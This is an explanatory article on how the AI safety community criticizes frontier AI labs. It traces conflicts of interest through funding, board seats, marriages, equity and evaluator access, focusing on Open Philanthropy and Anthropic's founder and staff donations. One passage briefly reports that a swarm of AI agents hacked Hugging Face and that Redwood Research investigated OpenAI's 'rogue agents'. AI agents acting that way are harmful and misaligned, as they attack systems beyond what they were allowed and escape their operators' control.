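# Public criticism of frontier AI labs by the AI safety community

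## The AI safety community, the frontier labs and the ties between them

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some of its members work for the labs, others used to, and many have friends or donors there. Members disagree about whether, when and how to criticize the labs in public.

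Suppose a researcher at a small nonprofit reads a lab's latest safety report and concludes that its tests do not support the company's claim about its new model. Two of the report's authors are former colleagues. The nonprofit is also short of money, and the lab's employees, who hold valuable shares, are among the people most likely to donate. The researcher can email the two authors, which would be private feedback, a negative judgement of a company's conduct that goes only to the company. Or the researcher can make the same judgement a public criticism by naming the lab and publishing it where outsiders can read it. Private feedback may get the next report corrected without the public learning that this one was wrong. If the researcher publishes, they may lose a friend and the nonprofit may lose a donor.

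The researcher in this example has a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal tie that could bias their judgement, whether or not it does. According to MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, a conflict "does not imply wrongdoing on anyone's part". The university requires researchers to eliminate some conflicts but often lets the work go ahead under conditions, and it relies on researchers to disclose their interests fully and promptly. The policy deals with financial ties, but personal ties are just as dense in AI safety. They can bias a critic toward sparing a friend or toward attacking a former employer to prove their independence.

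### Who criticizes, and what they depend on

Independent researchers and writers have the fewest formal obligations to the labs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is one of the more prolific. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic "a frustrating company". He praised it for bold stands and for a safety culture stronger than most, but judged that culture inadequate. Much of his material that week came from a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI bill, and he planned to cover the company's securities filing next. He needed no cooperation from Anthropic to use either. Critics like him need readers, as well as subscriptions, grants or savings to live on.

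Research organizations can have closer ties to the companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies the trajectory of AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but according to its *Support us* page it also receives funding from large AI companies such as Google and has contracts with them. It worked with OpenAI on a mathematics benchmark.

An evaluator is an outside organization that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims. Evaluators depend on access that a company grants and can withdraw, such as unreleased models, internal documents, staff time, meetings or even a board seat. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Developers sometimes give it nonpublic models and proprietary information. METR's *How we protect confidential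 information* (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and covers its funding and relationships with labs as well as technical secrets. An evaluator may therefore know much more about a lab than other outsiders do but be able to disclose less of what it knows.

The evaluators METR and Apollo Research both need labs to give them access, but they handle money differently. METR runs on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier labs. It does use large quantities of free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter the use of their models. Its rule on gifts was once looser. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that the organization was open to donations from individual lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers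 and their gifts stayed below half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, and the organization recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation.

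METR also helped develop the rules that critics now use to judge the labs. It prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measurements of what their models can do, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published set of rules on which safeguards each level of model capability requires. Such policies give outsiders something definite to check, namely whether a model has reached a given level and whether the protections for that level are in place.

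Watchdog groups compare the labs' conduct with outside standards or with the labs' own promises. Guidelight AI Standards, co-founded by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, does related work by setting safety benchmarks for AI companies. Such groups depend on donors and press attention. They usually have little access to the labs to lose, but a lab can pressure them in other ways. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. In TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Brendan Steinhauser, whose nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI had not been subpoenaed, said that OpenAI meant to silence its critics.

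Protest groups depend on volunteers and turnout. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

One of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on X that September, with a warning about unsafe development (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was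 correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Current employees such as Hubinger see things that outsiders don't, and they rely on the company for their salary, their shares and most of their daily contacts. Not all of them feel safe speaking up. When Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticized his employer over the subpoenas, he began with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to TechCrunch.

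Former employees no longer need the job, but they often still have shares in the lab, friends there and legal duties to it. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) chose which scenes from 2022 and 2023 to describe partly out of respect for the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed. Others publish as they leave, as Zoë Hitzig did when she announced her resignation from OpenAI in a guest essay in The New York Times (10News, *AI safety shake-up*).

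Some employees' criticism of a lab develops fully only after they leave. Zarkesh (2026) wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* about three months after quitting Anthropic, which he had joined in October 2024 and where he had risen to lead a research infrastructure team. He already doubted that the company's existence made the world better off. Hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media strengthened that doubt, and he reports that he did not appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". The letter also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Because his views changed as the people around him changed, his case alone cannot show whether his earlier or later view owed more to their influence.

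### How the ties formed

Many of these relationships go back to OpenAI, where the same people often worked on both safety and more capable models. When Anthropic (2021) introduced itself to the public, it listed its team's earlier work, including GPT-3 and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training, as well as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and research on learning from human preferences.

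OpenAI (2020) gave no sign of a quarrel when it announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". It said their new project would probably put less emphasis on products and more on research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished them well and said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship".

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei contributed. The founders did not explain their reasons in public until well after they had left. In a June 2026 interview reported by Business Today's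 *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026), Dario Amodei said he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust, and that the way to resolve it was for each side to "go off and do your thing".

Anthropic drew its early money and staff from the same circle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large financing round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. His fortune paid for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which has its own financial and family ties to the labs. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. For most of the next five years, safety researchers and policy experts were among the company's closest allies.

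By late 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and a market value of around $1 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the company's founders were billionaires who had promised to give away most of their wealth. This made them and others around the company a likely source of money for the nonprofits that scrutinize it. Meanwhile, relations with some old allies had soured. A public statement in November called Anthropic unsafe, and Adler told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic still aims to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

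People have kept moving between these organizations. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* records that Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic and then to the company Thinking Machines. Moves from funders to labs matter more for criticism because a funder's staff influence which critics get paid.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. (The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving the same month.) He had worked at Open Philanthropy since the beginning of 2019 and came to lead its "worldview investigations" team, which examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, especially those about advanced AI. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He now works on Claude's constitution, the document that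 describes that character, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* page.

In his announcement that he was joining Anthropic, Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and says that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. Among the arguments against joining, he takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the community's talent, and that this could make people less willing to speak out against the company.

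He negotiated his freedom to write before he started. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally up to date. He still expects social pressure to interfere, and would treat losing his public voice as a strong reason to leave. He does not consider it his duty to object every time he disagrees with the company.

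The shares troubled some readers more. In the comments, one asked why someone who would help shape Claude should stand to lose large sums if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. He said he would accept the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for personal reasons such as security and family, and would reconsider as he learned more. An Anthropic employee said that equity hardly affected his own judgement, and that he worried more about his social environment, his stable and prestigious job, and the appeal of inside knowledge. Another commenter answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk and that readers were entitled not to believe him.

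A few departures from Carlsmith's old team have spread such ties across several organizations. Tom Davidson left early in 2025 for Forethought, a research nonprofit, and Lukas Finnveden left that summer for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's staff page now lists Ajeya Cotra, whose reports on AI timelines and AI takeover Carlsmith counts among the project's results. When METR assesses Anthropic, people who once worked on the same questions for the same funder can be on opposite sides of the assessment.

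### The decisions a critic faces

Funding is the first tie to consider, because it is in place before a critic has found any fault. A critic needs to know whether the funder has a stake in the company, whether the company's founders and staff are or might become donors, and how far such support tends to change what people say. Anyone who relies on a lab's models or documents has a similar worry about access, and needs to know how useful that access is and whether labs really withdraw it from critics.

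A critic with a finding about a lab can take it to the company, to the public, or to the company first and the public later. Often more than one lab has done the same thing, so the critic must also choose which to name, and consider whether friendship has made Anthropic in particular an easier or harder target. The critic must also decide what to demand. Reformist critics ask labs to develop frontier AI more safely, while abolitionist critics believe no company should be developing it and ask labs to stop.

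Before publishing, a critic has reason to work out the personal risks, which may include losing a job or shares, or breaching a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids someone to speak ill of a company. The next step is to write the criticism and set out the evidence so that readers who trust neither the critic nor the lab can check it.

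## Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy was long the most likely funder of nonprofits that study or criticize the labs. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune supplied most of the $7 billion that the organization has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its leaders, staff and main donor have had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic through marriage, investments, board seats and jobs.

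To trace a funder's conflicts of interest, one can start with the people who can approve or block a grant: the donors, the board, the executives and the staff who investigate applications. The relevant ties are relatives at a company the grants could affect, shares in it, a seat on its board, and a job there before or after their role at the funder. Each tie needs a date, because a tie that began in 2021 cannot explain a grant made in 2017. It also needs a good source, ideally a statement by the person or company concerned.

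Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to show, but their existence doesn't prove that they changed which groups got money or made grantees keep quiet about the labs. Critics sometimes infer these effects from the ties alone.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy published a write-up of a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research it was funding. It hoped to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". Hoffman (2017) quoted this line in the discussion of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a post criticizing the grant.

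The write-up also disclosed that Karnofsky, who was to help oversee OpenAI for Open Philanthropy, was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and he lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Mathews and Goldman (2025) later reported the shared household too, in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant write-up before Open Philanthropy published it. Such a review can catch mistakes and protect confidential information, but it also gave OpenAI a chance to influence the public case for its own grant. The practice is common in this community. Joe Carlsmith showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to the communications staff of both organizations before he posted it, and said so in the post.

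By Hoffman's count in 2017, the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's previous AI safety grants combined. It was only about 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have, so some people thought the board seat was a bargain. Hoffman disagreed, reasoning that if OpenAI gave up a seat for a sum that made little difference to it, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Hoffman imagined someone deciding a year later where to put resources. That person would see one respected funder supporting both OpenAI and the other AI safety groups, hear no clear criticism of OpenAI from any of them, and take this for a consensus.

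Commenters under the post disagreed. One pointed out that OpenAI's backers had pledged about a billion dollars but OpenAI might not have received all of it yet, so $30 million could have been a much larger share of what it was able to spend at the time. Another said they had never come across anyone who took Open Philanthropy's involvement as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that if the money did matter to OpenAI, the grant was helping to scale up an organization that made the danger worse.

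People were still arguing about the grant years later. One defender, who had reviewed the correspondence from 2016 and discussed it with Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would have started anyway. Without the grant, in this defender's view, it would probably have run low on money sooner, and would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier. A skeptic compared AI research at that time to drawing balls from an urn at a fixed price per draw. In this comparison, more money buys more draws, and so a better chance of an impressive result that attracts the next investor.

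It is also unclear what the seat achieved. The defender said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. According to a second-hand account, the seat led to improvements that insiders cannot describe because they signed nondisclosure agreements. That may well be true, but it means outsiders cannot check the main argument for the grant.

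### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021. While he was on the board, Dario and Daniela Amodei both became vice presidents of the company. They then left to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky gave up his seat, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela, his wife, was a co-founder. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI had also ended. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in 2021 and remained until her removal in 2023.

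These friendships are older than either company. When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, Moskovitz thanked Daniela Amodei in a public comment for "luring him to San Francisco" about fourteen years earlier for Karnofsky's first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna.

Karnofsky gave his reasons for leaving in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He was no longer doing much grantmaking, but he had previously overseen it, and people were confused about his role. He wanted to get away from philanthropy's power dynamics. He also thought Open Philanthropy would be better off if his role in its funding decisions were clearer, especially since he was "married to the President of a major AI company". He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

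Karnofsky stayed only briefly at Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Mathews and Goldman that he had joined the company in January 2025. Anthropic had not announced the hire. He worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy as a member of the technical staff, reporting to chief science officer Jared Kaplan. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* no longer lists him as a board member, but the list is undated, so it doesn't show whether he was still on the funder's board when he started at Anthropic.

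Moskovitz sits on both of the boards that govern Coefficient Giving's staff. He is also an early investor in Anthropic, as the company's announcement of its 2021 financing round confirms. He invested personally rather than through Open Philanthropy, so at least one defender called it a stretch to say the funder had a conflict of interest. His role in governing the organization weakens that argument, as does the fact that most of its money has come from him and Tuna.

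*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the couple have since moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. The article gives no date for the transfer, and a press report is weaker evidence than a company's own list of its investors. If the report is right, Moskovitz and Tuna have given up most of what they could personally gain from that stake. Some conflict of interest would remain, because a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when their price rises.

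Unlike Moskovitz, Luke Muehlhauser owed formal duties to both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, because he led the funder's work on AI governance while he was a director of the company. In 2024 Anthropic announced that he was stepping down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser explained that the board role had come to conflict with the funder's policy advocacy. A director owes loyalty to the company, and some of the rules that an AI policy funder might support would restrict what that company can do.

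Some observers argued that he should have left Open Philanthropy instead of Anthropic's board. They thought a safety-minded director of Anthropic was more valuable than one more funder of policy work, and that Open Philanthropy could easily have replaced him with someone who held similar views. But he may not have given up much, since the right to fill his seat was due to pass that July to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

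### What the funder discloses, and when staff must step aside

In August 2017, five months after disclosing Karnofsky's engagement and household, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such information by default, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also removed most of its past disclosures from its website, leaving a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. It explained that some disclosures had seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees.

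Grant investigators still had to report relevant relationships internally, and the people who approved grants considered those relationships before deciding. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out every grant that involved a personal connection, because it believed it would then miss some of its best opportunities. This is reasonable for a funder in a small field, but it makes conflicts harder for outsiders to trace. The engagement behind the 2017 grant is public knowledge, but a similar tie behind a 2018 grant might never have become public.

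Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of its internal rules, says that each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and mentees, and anyone who supports the investigator financially. Investigators must update it at least once a year. The legal team then reviews it with the organization's leaders, and sometimes with the investigator, and recommends what to do. The mildest measure is to tell the other people who must approve the grant. The legal team can also call for an independent reviewer or require the investigator to withdraw from the case altogether.

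No relationship leads to recusal automatically. The decision depends on how intense the conflict is, the risk of actual or apparent bias, and whether someone else could reasonably do the review. The last condition matters a good deal in AI safety, because when everyone qualified to judge an application knows the applicant, the funder has a reason to leave a conflicted investigator in charge.

Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on inside information. Failing to disclose a conflict can count as a performance issue. These rules apply to "team members", and the public summary does not specify whether that includes a donor who sits on the board.

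Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, the older version, had almost the same procedure for disclosure and recusal. It also gave examples, such as a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee organization. The newer version drops the examples and adds that Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees and potential grantees, because a board member's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a funder's job. It suggests that staff attend board meetings as observers or send detailed feedback instead.

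The new passage discourages arrangements like Karnofsky's board seat at OpenAI, which was a nonprofit and a grantee. It would not cover Muehlhauser's board seat at Anthropic, because Anthropic is a for-profit company, although his duties conflicted in much the same way.

### Whether the ties changed grant decisions

The OpenAI grant gives the most reason for suspicion. It was by far the largest AI safety grant Open Philanthropy had made at the time, and it went to a lab that employed the future brother-in-law of Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky. The brother-in-law was also advising Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky lived with one of OpenAI's researchers, which could easily have made the lab seem more trustworthy to him, or just more familiar. It could also have given him better information about OpenAI than any other funder had. The known facts fit both possibilities, and an outsider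 would need to see the internal file to choose between them, including who else reviewed the grant and whether anyone argued against it.

There is less evidence about the ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz's investment was not a grant, so any effect of the ties on the funder's decisions would have to appear in how it treated other applicants. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, believes that it does. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for declining to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She says she now knows that it did so because it serves Anthropic's interests. She has also publicly accused the funder of refusing to support her organization for the same reason, as Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll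 give away billions. Where will it go?*.

Elmore knows firsthand what Open Philanthropy told her, but she inferred its motive, and other motives are possible. A funder might turn down a pause campaign because it thinks governments will never agree to a pause, or because it doubts that the campaign can attract support. Elmore complains that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then dismissed the idea of a pause because the protests were small. Karnofsky, the person with the closest tie to Anthropic, may not have been involved in the refusal. He says he had been working on AI risk and not on grants for about a year when he left in 2024.

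Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has a different explanation for what he sees as the funder's timidity. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said that Moskovitz became more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, projects had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The podcast's hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided".

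In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees it had surprised. Good Ventures chose the cuts by subject, and none of these accounts documents a grant that the funder refused or withdrew because the recipient had criticized a lab.

If Habryka is right, a group that loudly attacked a lab might still have been refused funding, because controversy was unwelcome whatever its target. The problem would then be a donor's concern for his reputation, not Anthropic's interests, so finding other donors would help but selling his Anthropic shares would not.

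The friendships and the grants may also have a common cause. Some critics say that Open Philanthropy steered talented people toward testing models and writing scaling policies because it trusted the labs too readily. Karnofsky certainly favored this approach, and wanted companies to watch for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to pausing if their protections were not ready. Someone who believes that the labs can be made safer from within will tend to fund work the labs can use, make friends there, and perhaps end up working for one. In that case, the marriage and the investments could be real conflicts of interest and still have had little effect on the grants.

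Karnofsky has responded to the charge of bias. When a reader suggested that he might be among the ten people in the world with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development, he replied that the world would pause if it were all up to him, and that he makes a point of telling people so. He added that almost everything he advocates would lower the value of his wife's shares if it affected them. He said she had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of them, partly because the decision was hers and partly because the shares carried voting rights that could affect how Anthropic is governed. He also thought that selling would do little to reduce the conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, even without equity.

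His support for a pause deserves some weight because it goes against his financial interest and he has repeated it in public, but it does not show how Open Philanthropy spent its money. Someone can want a worldwide pause and still decline to fund a campaign for one because he thinks it is hopeless, or recommend policies that let his wife's company continue in the meantime.

### Whether grantees held back

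Grantees could have become cautious without any threat from Open Philanthropy. In a 2025 post quoted by Transformer, it acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to correct its blind spots. A nonprofit with one large funder and no obvious replacement has reason to guess what that funder would dislike, even if it guesses wrong.

There is little direct evidence that grantees held back criticism. One member of the community reported hearing a few people complain that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies, out of fear of the effect on Anthropic. Someone else asked for specific examples. A third person said that people in the funder's circle habitually checked with others before saying or doing anything, and tended to criticize people more readily for acting than for failing to act. Such habits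 could easily suppress criticism of a lab, but they would also suppress any other bold statement. These are impressions, some of them second-hand, from people who do not name a grantee or any unpublished criticism.

An Open Philanthropy staff member has denied that the funder wants silence about AI companies. The staff member called the companies' safety and security precautions inadequate, and said that people should criticize specific reckless behavior and that whistleblowers deserve protection. The staff member also said that several grantees regularly criticize leading AI companies in their official communications, and that the funder has supported hundreds of people who disagree with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. The staff member has an interest in defending the funder, but outsiders can check the claim about grantees' criticism.

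In June 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a center-left outlet that later published "We need to be able to sue AI companies" and a favorable review of a book accusing those companies of risking human extinction. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* presented this as evidence that donors were buying coverage of their favorite cause. The two pieces also show that a grantee could criticize the industry harshly. But the grant was for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, so it is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy treats groups that mainly scrutinize the labs.

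Coefficient Giving is the primary funder of Transformer, a publication that covers AI. Transformer's article on Anthropic's wealth disclosed this tie and reported Elmore's accusation of corruption against Coefficient Giving. It also warned that many of the organizations that monitor Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff, and that donations from Anthropic's staff could make that worldview even more dominant. Few publications print such an accusation against their main funder. However, one article cannot show how other grantees behave, and a publication that discloses its funding may be unusually willing to take such risks. Finding criticism that grantees decided not to write would require asking them in confidence, or comparing what they published before and after their grants.

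The funder's current chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that it takes sides between the labs. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith in 2026, and he doubted that it had as much of a personal stake in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI as others did. His denial is more plausible than it would have been in 2021, because Karnofsky has since left. But Moskovitz is still on the board, and Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, whose gifts could provide a good part of its future budget.

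These ties could also bias criticism against a lab, though most of the suspicion has been that they protect labs. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organizations to analyze the breach. Redwood was then examining OpenAI with money from a funder whose largest donor had invested in OpenAI's main rival. If that connection biased Redwood's judgement, it could have made Redwood too hard on OpenAI.

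## Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

Most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away came from a fortune made at Facebook. The next large donors to AI safety will probably be people who got rich from Anthropic shares, and some of the nonprofits they are likely to support scrutinize Anthropic. The company's initial public offering in November 2026, at $83 a share, valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised but not yet issued. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described three sources of charitable money that depend on the share price: pledges by the seven founders, gifts by staff, which Anthropic matches, and a company-owned fund.

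### How shares become grants

Staff gifts may be the most likely of these to reach Anthropic's critics, because many people will decide separately where the money goes. Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge, adding three for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each from newer staff. Employees can give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets the donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The charity sells the shares and pays the chosen nonprofit in cash, so the size of the grant is proportional to the share price at the time of sale.

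About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the program. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The money may take even longer to reach working charities, because donor-advised funds don't have to pay out anything in a given year. Some staff got cash sooner, because in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares, Transformer reported.

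Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and Anthropic repeated it in the filing for its share listing, where it called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders must hold most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, but *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) puts each founder's sales in the listing at about $280 million.

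A founder who gave away nearly all their shares could still have a say in running Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Sataua (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that founders remain members of that company as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. Giving away the other 98% would remove most of a founder's financial interest in Anthropic, but a nonprofit that took the money would still have one of Anthropic's leaders as a donor.

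Anthropic announced the third source, its Public Benefit Fund, in October 2026 and has since put 846.8 million shares into it, about 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whom AI has harmed. It will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so a nonprofit that took its money would in effect be taking money from the lab.

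The table gives the approximate value of each source at the listing price of $83. TechCrunch's estimates for the staff program assumed a price of about $95, so they are scaled down to match.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Is it binding? | When it could be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | No | Some from about spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Yes, once the charity owns the shares; before that it depends on the program's terms | Mostly from spring 2027 |
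| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | Depends on the program's terms | After the staff gifts it matches |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a fund it owns | No timetable |

Anthropic has already paid out some money from outside these three sources. It pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy program and the charity GLIDE. It also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts that as policy spending, not charity. None of these recipients is an evaluator, so the payments are weak evidence of how the larger sums will affect the people who check Anthropic's work.

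### What Alexander Berger expects

Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the new donors might spend around $40 billion a year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traced the figure to a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy, and assumed they would spend a tenth of it each year. Both the total and the spending rate are uncertain. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

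Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of the money would come through Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors will each make up their own minds. In July he had said that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to dominate.

Much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field, so even a tiny fraction of the money would change it. One percent of the staff pledges would be about $200 million. In 2025 Coefficient's technical AI safety team, which had three grant investigators late that year, handled a little over $140 million in grants.

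Berger thinks philanthropy is well suited to paying for guardrails on AI, because governments move more slowly. He said of the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." He pointed out that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that an organization like Redwood Research would not exist without donations. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it is weaker when the donors own shares in the labs. Such donors may lose money if the scrutiny leads to strict regulation, even though they don't act on a lab's orders. Berger also has an interest, since Coefficient stands to receive some of the gifts.

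TNW also warned that budgets for examining the labs could come to rise and fall with the labs' share prices. A serious accident might make investors sell just as the public most needed an investigation. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. A charity that sells donated shares promptly and invests the proceeds elsewhere avoids most of this risk. If it holds the shares in the hope of a higher price, its grantees will have more to gain from Anthropic's success.

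### A hypothetical budget

Because money also arrives through funders like Coefficient, a nonprofit can depend on lab wealth more than its list of donors suggests. Take a hypothetical nonprofit with a budget of $4 million. It gets $2 million from Coefficient, $1 million from lab staff and $1 million from other donors. Its exposure is the share of its budget that comes from people who own lab shares. If only the staff gifts count, its exposure is:

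$1 million ÷ $4 million = 25%

Now suppose that half of Coefficient's money came from lab shareholders. Half of the $2 million grant would then count as well:

($1 million + $1 million) ÷ $4 million = 50%

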